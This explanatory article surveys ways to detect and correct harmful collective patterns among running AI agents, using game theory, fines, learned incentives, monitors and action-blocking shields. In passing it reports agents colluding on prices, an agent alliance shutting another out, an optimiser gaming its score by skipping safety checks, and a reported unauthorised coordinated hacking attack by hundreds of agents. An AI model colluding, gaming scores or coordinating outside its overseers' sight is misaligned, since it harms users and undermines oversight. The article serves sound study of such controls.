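# Live intervention against harmful collective behaviour in multi-agent systems

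## What a harmful collective pattern is and how a live intervention works

A multi-agent system is a set of programs, called agents, that act in a shared environment. Each agent observes part of the environment, decides and acts without a person approving every step. Warehouse robots, automated pricing tools and assistants built on large language models can all be agents, and they affect one another through what they share, such as floor space, customers, computing time and messages. A harmful collective pattern is a lasting regularity in the agents' joint behaviour that does damage, although nobody built any single agent to produce it. Live intervention means correcting the pattern while the agents are still running, and the intervener is the person, program or institution that corrects it.

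Every agent has an objective, which is what it is supposed to achieve, and a policy, which is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. A learning agent receives a numerical reward from the environment after each action, and a training algorithm adjusts its policy to increase those rewards. A language-model agent usually gets its objective as written instructions. During use, it responds to the text it is given, and no reward changes its policy. A fine therefore changes a learning agent's policy through the training algorithm, but it can affect a language-model agent only if it appears in the text the agent reads.

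### Acceptable parts, harmful whole

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, trace the harm to a gap between what the designer wants the whole system to do and what the designer specifies for each agent. Designers usually can't derive the right behaviour for each agent from the global goal, so they write local stand-ins, typically a reward and a set of observations per agent, and hope that these together produce the intended result. Harmful emergence is behaviour that satisfies every local specification but violates the global one.

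In a small demonstration by Altmann and colleagues, two agents stand in two rooms joined by one door, and each must reach a target in the other room. Each agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching its target, so it takes the shortest path. Both start at the same distance from the door, arrive together and block each other until the run ends after 30 steps with neither target reached. Either agent alone would have reached its target by the shortest path. When the researchers changed the step penalties, or trained one agent to make a short detour, both agents got through in 13 to 17 steps on average.

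The definition assumes that someone knows the global specification accurately, which its proponents concede may not be true in practice. It also attributes the fault to the system's design, and the remedies they propose are design changes, so one could fairly read it as an argument for fixing the system before it runs.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) gives a definition for running systems. Designers declare a set of norms, each a test that the state of the system passes or fails at any moment. A negative emergent norm exists when the probability of failing such a test stays above a chosen threshold, even though no agent's policy encodes the violation. This definition adds a persistence requirement, so a single momentary failure does not count, and it gives a monitor a probability to measure. However, it misses any harm that no declared norm covers.

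Hoarding is a good first case because it shows how much depends on the chosen norm. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three language-model agents compete for one graphics processor. Each agent needed ten hours, split into a six-hour block and then a four-hour block, but only 20 cheap hours were available. An agent that had just finished a block could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this favour cost nothing, agents A and C tended to promote each other, and in one log A gave its reason as "Creating an ally". A and C used up all 20 cheap hours, and B could not afford the expensive ones.

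The alliance damaged B's access, but it completed two whole jobs, while the plain queue would have completed none. If the queue had run in order, all three agents would have finished the long block after 18 hours. The two cheap hours left would have been too few for anyone's short block, and no agent could have paid the higher rate.

Collusion also appeared in the same experiments. Three sellers with a production cost of 10 posted prices for ten rounds, and the seller with the lowest price won the sale. The sellers could message one another, but no instruction mentioned coordination. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusive if prices climbed or stayed high. One of five runs met that test with plain instructions, none of five with added advice to value long-term returns, and three of five with both that advice and a patient, long-term persona. These results show that collusion can arise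 unprompted, but five runs per condition are too few to show much about how often. Collusion is also a concern outside simulations. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) includes the German retail petrol market among its case studies of algorithmic collusion.

A cascade doesn't require rivalry between agents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes experiments that planted one error in the instructions of the first agent in a workflow and tracked what share of the agents adopted it. In chains of agents, the error spread step by step, and when an agent received it from several neighbours, the repeated exposures compounded. Cascades can also happen in markets. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates firms that undercut one another until the market collapses. This makes it difficult to police pricing agents one at a time, because the same price cut that would break a cartel also contributes to a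 crash.

In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents coordinated without authorisation, using an unsanctioned message board to organise an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, as the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, Chidichimo (2026) concludes more generally that individually innocuous messages can together support a violation.

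### A game with ten agents

A small game shows how agents can end up in a bad pattern without malice or malfunction. Ten agents hold 10 tokens each. Each decides how many tokens to put in a common pot. The environment triples the pot and pays it out in ten equal shares. An agent that contributes *c* tokens, when all ten together contribute *C*, receives

10 − *c* + 0.3 × *C*

If everyone contributes everything, *C* is 100 and each agent gets 30. If nobody contributes, each keeps its 10. If one agent free-rides while the other nine contribute everything, the free-rider keeps its 10 and gets 27 from the pot, for a total of 37, while the others get 27 each.

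Whatever the others do, an agent ends with 7 more by keeping all ten tokens than by contributing them, because each contributed token returns only 0.3 to its owner. Game theorists say that keeping the tokens strictly dominates contributing them. All ten agents have the same incentive, so all ten keep their tokens, and each ends with 10 instead of the 30 it would have if everyone contributed. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing its own choice alone. An agent that contributed all its tokens while the others kept theirs would drop from 10 to 3.

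*Translucent Players* (2016) defines a social dilemma as a game with exactly one equilibrium and exactly one outcome that maximises welfare, the sum of what all the agents receive, where every player does better in the welfare-maximising outcome than in the equilibrium. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) explains that a pot game has this structure only if the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players. Contributing reduces total welfare if the multiplier is below 1, and there is no dilemma if it is above the number of players, because a contributor then gets back more than it put in. A multiplier of 3 among ten agents is well within this range.

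Total output is one way to judge an outcome, and inequality is another. The Gini index measures inequality on a scale from 0, when all agents have the same amount, to 1, when one agent holds everything.

| Agents contributing all | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Welfare | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | – | 300 | 0 |
| 9 | 27 | 37 | 280 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 15 | 25 | 200 | 0.125 |
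| 1 | 3 | 13 | 120 | 0.075 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 100 | 0 |

The row with the lowest welfare is also perfectly equal, so a monitor that tracked only inequality would raise an alarm as welfare fell but stop once the collapse was complete. In the hoarding experiment, by contrast, counting only finished jobs would have favoured the alliance that shut B out. An intervener probably needs both measures and has to decide how to trade them off.

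People often don't play the way the theory predicts; *Translucent Players* notes that they cooperate a great deal in social dilemmas. Recent language models are closer to the prediction. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six of them in four dilemmas, including a three-player version of the pot game, and found that all defected throughout when they played once with no supporting mechanism. The benchmark concerns agents that pursue their own payoff, so the result may not carry over to agents with other instructions.

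Harmful collective patterns get worse in larger groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who copied the assistants of more successful peers, and in larger groups the population drifted to selfish strategies and low welfare. This is probably partly because the multiplier in the paper's pot game stays at 2 whatever the group size, so a contributor recovers half of its stake in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. The paper gives an everyday example of the same structure, in which many assistants share one rate-limited online service and each gains by sending more requests, but the service slows down for everybody.

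The game describes hoarding and overuse well but collusion badly, because colluding sellers have already solved their dilemma by cooperating at their customers' expense. In that case the intervener wants to break up the cooperation, and welfare has to include people outside the game. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open problem in the field.

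### The intervention loop

A live intervention follows the same steps whatever the harm. The intervener observes the agents, detects a problem, attributes it to particular agents or messages, acts, checks whether the action worked, and ends the correction. Some approaches deliberately skip attribution.

Alqithami's system, which so far runs in simulation, is a fairly complete example. It logs each agent's observations, actions and rewards in a tamper-evident record. For detection it uses a cumulative-sum test. At each step, the test subtracts the normal level and a little slack from a warning statistic, then adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. In the ten-agent game, the statistic could be the number of tokens withheld, with a normal level of 0, a slack of 5 and a threshold of 20. If one free-rider withholds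 10 tokens a round, the total grows by 5 a round and the alarm comes in round five. By then the free-rider has 35 more tokens than it would have had by contributing. A lower threshold would shorten this detection delay but cause more false alarms.

To attribute the harm, the system traces chains of influence back from the violation to the agents that started them, giving long chains less weight than short ones, and ranks agents by their scores over the last 25 steps. The highest-ranked agents then lose reward in proportion to their scores. An agent that triggers two penalties within 100 seconds gets a software patch that blocks the offending actions. If the system flags possible collusion, it throttles the links between the agents involved. After three separate alarms within 300 seconds, it freezes all learning and calls in a human operator. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop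 Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) uses an escalation formula in which the response starts at a base level for the type of violation and rises with the length of the agent's record, up to level 4.

Checking is the step designers can most easily neglect, and Chidichimo's experiments show why it matters. In recorded rounds of the game Among Us, where crewmates try to vote out hidden impostors, he removed the context that supported a wrong vote against an innocent crewmate. Votes against that crewmate fell from 89% to 39%, but 63% of the new votes still went against a crewmate. Applied to correct votes, the same procedure cut them from 92% to 54%. An intervener that checked only whether the flagged action had stopped would have counted both drops as successes.

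An intervention also needs a rule for when to end. Alqithami's freeze lifts once the share of violations falls below its own seven-day average, which is a lenient standard for a system that has behaved badly all week. *AgentTether* (2026), a supervisor for language-model agents, picks the least disruptive response available and largely stops intervening once the agent has completed the expected corrections. How soon an intervention can safely end depends on whether the system recovers by itself. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), a committed minority of agents pushed a population of security monitors toward one decision. After the experimenters removed or replaced that minority, average behaviour moved back toward its original level, even after thirty rounds of pressure. Other systems cannot recover. In a shared-resource game used by Willis and colleagues, a full stock is permanently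 emptied if every agent extracts at the higher rate for a single round.

The intervener in this loop can act in several ways. A penalty makes a particular agent worse off for its behaviour but leaves the behaviour possible. A hard limit makes an action impossible by blocking it, capping its rate or cutting a link. Redistribution moves resources or rewards between agents, regardless of who is at fault. A public sanction is a penalty or limit that is set out beforehand in a published rule and applied only on evidence of a breach. A halt stops the whole system.

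Training, by contrast, shapes policies before agents go into use, and an audit examines the record after the damage has happened. For agents that keep learning during operation, a penalty is both a live correction and a training signal, so the distinction is less clear. The argument for intervening live is that the harmful pattern may not exist until the agents interact. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* found that alerts which an isolated agent judged almost identically led to sharply different outcomes in a population. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that whether a population gets stuck in a misaligned state varies with the underlying model and even with the pair of opinions at issue. But *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* also used a population's behaviour without an attacker to forecast how far it would shift under attack, which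 suggests that testing whole populations in advance can catch some of what tests of single agents miss.

There are five positions on how to run the loop, or whether to rely on it at all. Some would change agents' rewards so that they no longer gain by contributing to a harm. Others trust only limits on what agents can do, up to a complete halt. Advocates of redistribution would move resources directly, without assigning blame, while advocates of public rules want graduated sanctions that the agents and their owners can foresee. Sceptics of live correction would spend the effort on design and testing before deployment. They disagree about whether anyone can notice a harmful pattern in time to correct it, whether a collective harm can be attributed to particular agents, and whether penalties change behaviour or only hard limits do. They also disagree about how much output, fairness and privacy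 an intervention may sacrifice, who may intervene, and who can overrule the intervener.

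## The case for changing what agents are paid

An agent in the ten-agent game keeps its tokens because keeping them leaves it better off. The most direct correction is to change that incentive by charging agents for harmful actions or rewarding them for helpful ones.

The idea comes from economics. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts how Arthur Pigou used the example of industrial smoke, which harms people other than the factory's owner. A tax equal to the damage makes the owner bear its cost. The owner can then fit a filter, produce less, or pay the tax and carry on. Governments widely use corrective taxes of this kind.

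The main advantage of changing what agents are paid is that the intervener needs to know little about them. It must observe what an agent did and estimate the damage, but it need not find out whether the cause was a badly written reward, a selfish owner or a good private reason. This suits a system whose agents belong to different owners and run on code that nobody else can inspect. Agents can still act if they pay the charge, so a well-chosen charge stops only behaviour whose benefit is smaller than the harm it does.

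### A charge of 2.7 per token

In the ten-agent game, each token in the pot pays 0.3 to every agent. An agent that withholds one token therefore gains 0.7 and costs the other nine agents 2.7 in total. If the intervener charges 2.7 for each withheld token, an ordinary agent loses 2 by keeping one, so it contributes all ten of its tokens. If all the agents are ordinary, welfare is 300 and no agent pays the charge.

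Now suppose one agent has an urgent use for its tokens, such as a computation that must finish before the pot pays out, so that each token it keeps is worth 4 to it. Keeping a token gains this agent 3.7 and costs it 2.7, so it keeps all ten and pays 27. The other nine contribute 90 tokens and receive 27 each, or 243 in total. The urgent agent has 40 from its own tokens and 27 from the pot. Welfare is 310, against 300 if a rule forced everyone to contribute. The charge itself doesn't change the total, because it moves tokens without destroying them. (The 27 tokens collected would exactly cover the loss of 3 that each of the other nine suffers, though how to use the revenue is a question about redistribution.)

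A charge equal to the harm works this well because an agent then keeps a token only if it values the token at more than the 3 it would produce in the pot. The charge doesn't have to be exact in this example, since any charge between 0.7 and 3.7 leads to the same 310. Below that range the ordinary agents free-ride, and above it the urgent agent contributes its tokens too and the extra 10 is lost. Precision matters more when agents' private values vary widely. With a charge of 1, an agent that valued its tokens at 1.5 each would keep them, even though each would produce 3 in the pot.

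So far the intervener has caught every withheld token. If it catches an agent only with probability *p*, an agent that gains *g* from the behaviour expects to pay *p* times the fine *F*. The fine deters it only if

*F* > *g* / *p*

An agent that withholds all ten tokens gains 7, so if the intervener catches one case in four, the fine must exceed 28 to deter it. If the intervener also wants to charge for the harm of 27, the fine must be 27 divided by a quarter, or 108, which is more than any agent in the game has. A lone free-rider ends the round with 37, so if the intervener can't take earnings from earlier rounds, no fine will deter once the chance of being caught falls below about 19%. Fining innocent agents also weakens deterrence, because offending then raises an agent's chance of a fine by less. These calculations assume that the agent knows its chance of being caught. A learning agent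 discovers this only by being fined, so it may learn slowly from a large fine that it rarely incurs.

### An intervener that learns what to pay

In most systems nobody can work out the right charge by hand, and the intervener has to find it while the agents adapt. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) proposed a method for doing this when agents learn by gradient ascent, with each agent repeatedly adjusting its policy a little in the direction that raises its own reward.

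Ordinary trial-and-error learning works poorly for the intervener here because the payments it makes in a round affect welfare only later, by changing what the agents learn from that round and therefore how they act. The method has the intervener predict the agents' next learning step and choose payments that improve the predicted result.

Write θᵢ for the parameter that sets how often agent *i* cooperates, Vᵢ for the reward the agent expects from the game, Bᵢ for the extra payment it expects from the intervener (negative for a punishment) and W for welfare, the sum of all the Vᵢ. The agent updates its policy by

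Δθᵢ = ηᵢ × ∂(Vᵢ + Bᵢ)/∂θᵢ

where ηᵢ is the size of its learning step. If the steps are small, welfare after all the agents have updated is roughly

W + Σᵢ Δθᵢ × ∂W/∂θᵢ

The intervener controls a set of numbers, φ, that define its payment rule. Only the Bᵢ depend on φ, so the intervener increases predicted welfare by changing φ as follows:

Δφ = λ × [ Σᵢ ηᵢ × ∂²Bᵢ/∂φ∂θᵢ × ∂W/∂θᵢ − α × ∂‖B‖/∂φ ]

Here ∂W/∂θᵢ is the gain to everyone if agent *i* cooperates more often. The second derivative in front of it measures how strongly a change in the payment rule pushes agent *i* toward cooperating. The last term, with weight α, penalises large payments. λ is the intervener's step size.

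The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the rule. Two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its victim 0. Whatever the other agent does, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so welfare rises by 2. Suppose the intervener only pays a bonus for cooperating. A larger bonus pushes both agents toward cooperation, which raises welfare, so the intervener keeps increasing the bonus. Once it passes 1, the agents start to cooperate more often.

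Baumann and colleagues tested the full rule on this game and two others with the same payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In Chicken, a lone defector gets 3.5 and a lone cooperator 2, so defecting is better only if the other agent cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator 0, so defecting is better only if the other agent also defects. Each pair played 4,000 rounds, starting with a 25% chance of cooperating, and the intervener could add or subtract at most 3 per agent per round. The table gives the probability that both agents cooperate at the end.

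| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervener | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Intervener active | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 rounds after switch-off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Active, revenue-neutral | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Active, working from estimates | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

After the switch-off, cooperation survived fully only in the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already a Nash equilibrium. It collapsed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, mutual cooperation fell by about half, but welfare was still 5.73 out of a possible 6 because a lone defector does little damage in that game.

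A revenue-neutral intervener may only move rewards from one agent to the other. This restriction made little difference in Chicken, where the task is to stop one agent exploiting the other. Baumann and colleagues suggest that in the Stag Hunt the intervener needs to make mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less so, which it cannot do by transferring rewards between two agents that act alike. The Stag Hunt figure had a standard deviation of 45 points across runs, about what one would see if seven runs in ten succeeded and the rest failed completely.

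The last row is probably the most informative about practice. In the other rows, the intervener had exact values for the gradients in the formula. When it had to estimate them from play, cooperation fell and payments rose, from 0.77 to 3.31 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, payments averaged 4.89 per round, more than the 4 points that full cooperation adds to welfare. Even in this row, the intervener could see the agents' internal parameters. The paper describes how to infer these from behaviour but leaves testing that method to future work.

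The method scaled to a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten agents, but it worked less well in games with more structure. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) applied it to the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Training took more than 100,000 episodes and never produced consistent cooperation. In one of five runs, an agent ended up worse off than if both had taken every coin they could.

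### Agents that pay each other, and designers that pay them all

Later work kept the idea of predicting how payments change learning, and made it more stable. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) removed the central intervener and let each agent learn to reward the others out of its own earnings. After the recipients update their policies, the paying agent observes their new behaviour and adjusts its payments by tracing the effect back through those updates.

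One test was the Escape Room, where an agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but only if another agent loses 1 point by pulling a lever. Ordinary learning agents never solved it. Giving them a "send a reward" action helped only in some runs, because the giver learns from the current episode and the benefit of a reward appears in later ones. Agents using the new method came close to the best possible total of 9 points. In Cleanup, a game where apples grow only if somebody clears a polluted river, one agent specialised in cleaning while the other picked the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

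These agents maximise their own rewards, however. When the researchers paired one with an ordinary learner in a Prisoner's Dilemma, it rewarded its partner for cooperating and then defected, and the pair ended up worse off than under mutual cooperation. Yang and colleagues list as open problems that agents can misuse incentives and that recipients can't refuse them.

A central designer whose objective is total welfare avoids that problem. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) built one on the same principle in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*. In a game with five agents and a door that opens only if two of them pull a lever, the designer learned to pay the two lever-pullers slightly more than their cost of 1 and the other three nothing. Total welfare after subtracting the payments was about 26, the optimum. A designer that used standard reinforcement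 learning succeeded in one run out of eight. In the same study, Baumann's rule became numerically unstable in games with more than one state.

The new designer also found a poor shortcut. In a simulated economy where its score combined output and equality, it quickly raised the score by taxing skilled agents until incomes were nearly uniform. Output then crashed and took tens of thousands of episodes to recover. A designer can recover from that in simulation, but an intervener in a live system would be experimenting on real users.

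More recently, researchers have used language models to design incentives. *LLM Economist* (2025) uses them for both the tax planner and the workers. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol rewrite reward programs for learning agents, using a diagnostic module that measured what each reward encouraged and which agent got the credit. Rewards rewritten this way gave the highest task returns in all three test environments. The rewriting happened during training, so the method is more suited to preparing incentives than to correcting them live, but one of the results applies to both.

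In a simulated kitchen, one cook had to pass ingredients over a counter to another, who put them in the pot. Paying a bonus only to the cook at the pot prevented cooperation, while splitting the same bonus equally between the two cooks enabled it. A corrective payment of the right size can therefore still fail if it goes to the wrong agent.

### Agents that only read the price

All these methods assume agents that learn from rewards. For a deployed language-model agent, a price is only text. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) measured how such agents respond to it. An agent could collect a guaranteed reward of 0.35, or give it up and pay a fee to look up a safety fact that another agent needed. Team success was worth 1 point, and Malenfant varied the agent's share of that point. With a fee of 0.10, for example, the agent gains from the lookup only if its share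 is above 0.45.

Three models switched close to the predicted share, with average errors across nine fees of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Sol never made the lookup just below the threshold and always made it just above. This is good evidence that a stated price can change the behaviour of some language-model agents almost exactly as the theory predicts, without any training.

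Other models barely reacted to price. Claude Fable 5 made the lookup in 97.9% of the cases where doing so left it worse off, although it identified the better-paid option every time. In its explanations, it sometimes put protecting the other agent first. This is good behaviour, but it means that an intervener could hardly have changed the model's behaviour by changing the price in that test. When Fable 5 played the full game without scripted partners, its lookup rate fell from 56% to 6% as the fee rose from 0 to 0.15, so its sensitivity to price depended heavily on the setting.

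Malenfant also shows how rewarding results can go wrong. An automatic optimiser rewrote the instructions of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to increase the overall score. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while lookups fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on certain options tending to be unsafe. When Malenfant changed which options these were, success dropped to 12.5% and then to zero. An intervener that wants agents to check for hazards should probably reward useful checks. A second optimiser in the same paper does this by comparing outcomes with and without each lookup.

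Older models give more reasons for caution:

- **Units.** *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) rescaled all the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which should make no difference to an agent that maximises them. GPT-4o became more selfish as the numbers shrank. Claude 3.5 Haiku, playing in Vietnamese at a tenth of the usual scale, apparently misread the units and maximised its penalties.
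- **Roles.** *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) examines agents whose assigned personas pull them away from the best-paid choice even when they can see the payoffs.
- **Experience.** Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had Qwen 2.5 models play a ten-round pot game in groups of four. People contribute less as such a game goes on, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size, and Teo concludes that the models do not revise their beliefs about the other players between rounds. Agents like these may not learn from repeated fines either, though the models are small and date from 2024.

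Agents can also agree on payments among themselves. Of the six models Tewolde and colleagues tested, only the older GPT-4o had cooperated much in one-off dilemmas. The researchers then let the models write contracts. Each agent proposed payments between the players that depended on their actions, the agents voted, and the winning proposal took effect if they accepted it. In the benchmark's Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Under a contract that makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 2, each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

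Contracts raised average welfare from 0.07 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. Welfare reached 0.70 when agents handed decisions to a mediator, 0.59 with repeated play, and at most 0.32 with reputation. When the researchers simulated users moving to whichever models earned most, welfare under contracts rose to almost 1. Contracts therefore led competition to strengthen cooperation, which it had previously weakened.

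Contracts need no outside money, because one player's payment is another's income. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this budget balance. They list it alongside incentive compatibility, which requires that following the intended policy be each agent's best choice. But someone has to enforce the contract, and it is still an equilibrium for every agent to reject every contract and defect. Contracts also protect only the parties who sign them, so colluding sellers could use one to hold their cartel together.

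### Who knows the harm, and who pays?

Sceptics object that an intervener must know the harm before it can price it, and must then pay for the correction. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) partly answers the first objection by proving that an intervener can learn what agents want by paying them and watching how they respond. In the paper's model, the principal, which offers the payments, starts out knowing nothing about the agents' preferences. The agents can use any no-regret learning algorithm, meaning one whose average shortfall against the best single action in hindsight shrinks to zero.

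A principal can learn an agent's preferences by repeatedly adjusting its payments to make the agent's total reward as small as possible, while the agent tries to make it large. The process settles when the payments exactly cancel the agent's preferences and leave it indifferent, so the principal can infer those preferences from the average payments. Simply raising the payment for an action until the agent takes it fails because learning agents also respond to past payments. The number of rounds required grows polynomially with the number of possible joint actions, which is about 26 billion for ten agents that can each contribute 0 to 10 tokens.

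This procedure also reveals only what agents gain. Information about the harm to outsiders, such as a cartel's customers, has to come from another source.

The cost of the correction depends mainly on whether the good outcome can sustain itself. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, studied an intervener that can pay but not fine. It knows the game and wants to move the agents to a particular Nash equilibrium. In a game where each agent makes one choice per round and rewards lie between 0 and 1, it pays an agent as follows:

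- a small amount α if the agent and all the others play their target actions;
- 1 + α if the agent plays its target action but somebody else does not;
- nothing if the agent departs from its target action.

The larger payment protects an agent from the others' mistakes, and α makes the target action strictly better in every case. An agent therefore loses at least α each time it departs from that action. If its average regret, the shortfall just described, is at most *r* per round, it can depart in at most a fraction *r*/α of rounds. With *n* agents, the average payment to each is then at most α + *nr*/α. Setting α to √(*nr*) reduces this bound to 2√(*nr*). For ten agents with an average regret of 0.001, the bound is 0.2 per round, and it falls toward zero as the agents learn.

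For typical learning algorithms, the average payment shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. Total payments keep growing, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is always enough, because agents can stay at a bad equilibrium until the money runs out. In games with several moves, if the intervener sees only the moves agents make and not what they would have done in situations that didn't arise, no constant cap on payments per round is enough in general. Steering still works in these games if the cap can grow, but halving the average payment then takes 256 times as many rounds.

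This result doesn't apply to full contribution in the ten-agent game, because full contribution is not an equilibrium there. Each agent always gains 7 by withholding its tokens, so an intervener that could only pay would have to offer each agent slightly more than 7 every round, or about 70 per round in total. That may still be worth paying, since full contribution raises welfare by 200. Zhang and colleagues allow for such cases in the 2025 paper, where the principal accepts permanent payments as long as its gain exceeds them.

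An intervener that can fine agents is in a better position, because if the fine deters them, nobody incurs it and the payments stop even though the temptation remains. The intervener in the 2018 Prisoner's Dilemma experiments learned this approach on its own. It first rewarded cooperation, which was cheap while cooperation was rare, and later switched to punishing defection, which became cheap as defection grew rare. Payments fell toward zero, but the intervener still had to monitor every round, and the agents went back to defecting when the researchers switched it off.

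## The case for limiting what agents can do

A hard limit blocks an action the first time an agent attempts it, so the intervener doesn't have to wait for the agent to learn from repeated fines. If the action only carries a charge, the agent can still take it, and may pay the charge, misread it or, like some of the language models in Malenfant's tests, barely react to it. A hard limit also works the same way whether the agent attempts the action because of a selfish owner, a software fault or a mistaken instruction.

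Limits are particularly suited to harms that happen all at once. In the shared-stock game of Willis and colleagues, capping the number of heavy extractors would prevent a permanent loss that a later fine could not repair.

### A cliff at 80 tokens

Suppose the pot in the ten-agent game now pays nothing unless it holds at least 80 tokens, just as a server may run normally up to a certain load and then crash. The intervener still charges 2.7 for each withheld token. Three of the agents have urgent uses for their tokens, so each token they keep is worth 4 to them. The table shows the results as more of these three withhold all their tokens. As before, the charge moves tokens without changing the total.

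| Urgent agents withholding | Tokens in pot | Pot pays out | Value of kept tokens | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 90 | 270 | 40 | 310 |
| 2 | 80 | 240 | 80 | 320 |
| 3 | 70 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

The first two withholders each add 10 to welfare, but the third reduces it by 200. If all three pay the charge and withhold, the seven ordinary agents end up with nothing. Capping the number of withholders at two gives a welfare of 320.

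An urgent agent that knew the other two were withholding would contribute, because it would get 24 from the pot, more than the 13 it would keep from its own 40 after a charge of 27. But the agents choose at the same time, so none of them knows what the others will do. If all three withhold with the same probability, that probability is about 69% in equilibrium. The pot then fails in about a third of rounds, and welfare averages about 252. A charge above 3.7 per token would make everyone contribute and raise welfare to 300, but the intervener would need to know how much the urgent agents gain by withholding to set it, whereas it only needs to know the point at which the pot fails to set the cap.

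The cap does not determine who gets the two places. Without a charge, ordinary agents also gain by withholding, and if two of them took the places, welfare would be only 260. Keeping the charge of 2.7 alongside the cap solves this, because then only urgent agents gain by withholding.

### Blocking single actions

The mildest hard limit blocks one action at a time. For learning agents, the most developed version is a shield, a program that removes unsafe actions from an agent's options or replaces an unsafe choice before it takes effect. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) contrasts soft penalties with shields, which can provide a formal guarantee by filtering actions at run time.

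The software computes a typical shield in five steps:

1. The designer writes a safety specification in a formal language, as a statement about the whole run, such as "the pot never holds fewer than 80 tokens".
2. The software turns the statement into a monitor, which tracks the run and enters a bad state once nothing that happens later could undo the violation.
3. It combines the monitor with a model of the environment that lists every state that could follow each action.
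4. It starts with all the states in which the monitor is not bad, and deletes any state where no action is certain to keep the system among those that remain. It repeats this until no more states drop out.
5. In each surviving state, the shield permits only actions whose every possible outcome is another surviving state.

The repeated deletion lets a shield act early. A robot moving too fast to brake before a wall has not yet crashed, but every action open to it leads to a crash, so the software deletes that state and then blocks the actions that lead into it. Some shields tolerate a small risk. The method in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of every action in every state and applies a threshold. In one demonstration, the shield kept an agent a minimum distance from lava, and that distance depended on whether the threshold was 1% or 0.1%.

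With several agents, whether an action is safe can depend on what the others do at the same moment. A central shield can check the agents' combined actions, but it has to control every agent at every step. Alternatively, each agent can have its own list of permitted actions, called a mask. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how masks can reduce the team's performance. In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. The result is unsafe only if both choose 1, and the team does best if the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. A mask that permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does must forbid both agents from choosing 1, which rules out the best outcome.

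In the cliff game, masks of this kind would leave the agents no permitted action, since even contributing is unsafe if enough others withhold. A designer could name two agents that may withhold and require the other eight to contribute. Every combination of permitted actions is then safe, but welfare reaches 320 only if the designer happens to name two of the urgent agents.

Adalat and colleagues deal with the problem by giving each agent an obligation and letting the others rely on it. In one of their test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through to a goal. The specification requires the runner to have a way back until it reaches the goal. A mask designed without assumptions about the door-holders has to keep the runner out of the doorways. If the holders' masks stop them from leaving their plates too early, the runner's mask can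 safely let it through.

These obligations depend on one another, so the software certifies the whole set, called a contract, at once. It uses the same repeated deletion, but keeps a state only if it can find a mask for each agent such that every combination of permitted actions is safe. If a run starts in a certified state and every agent stays within its mask, the specification holds with certainty, whatever policies the agents have learned. The agents need no central controller while they run. The guarantee has three main conditions:

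- The model must include every outcome that matters for safety.
- Each agent must be able to work out its mask from what it observes.
- Contracts may change only between runs.

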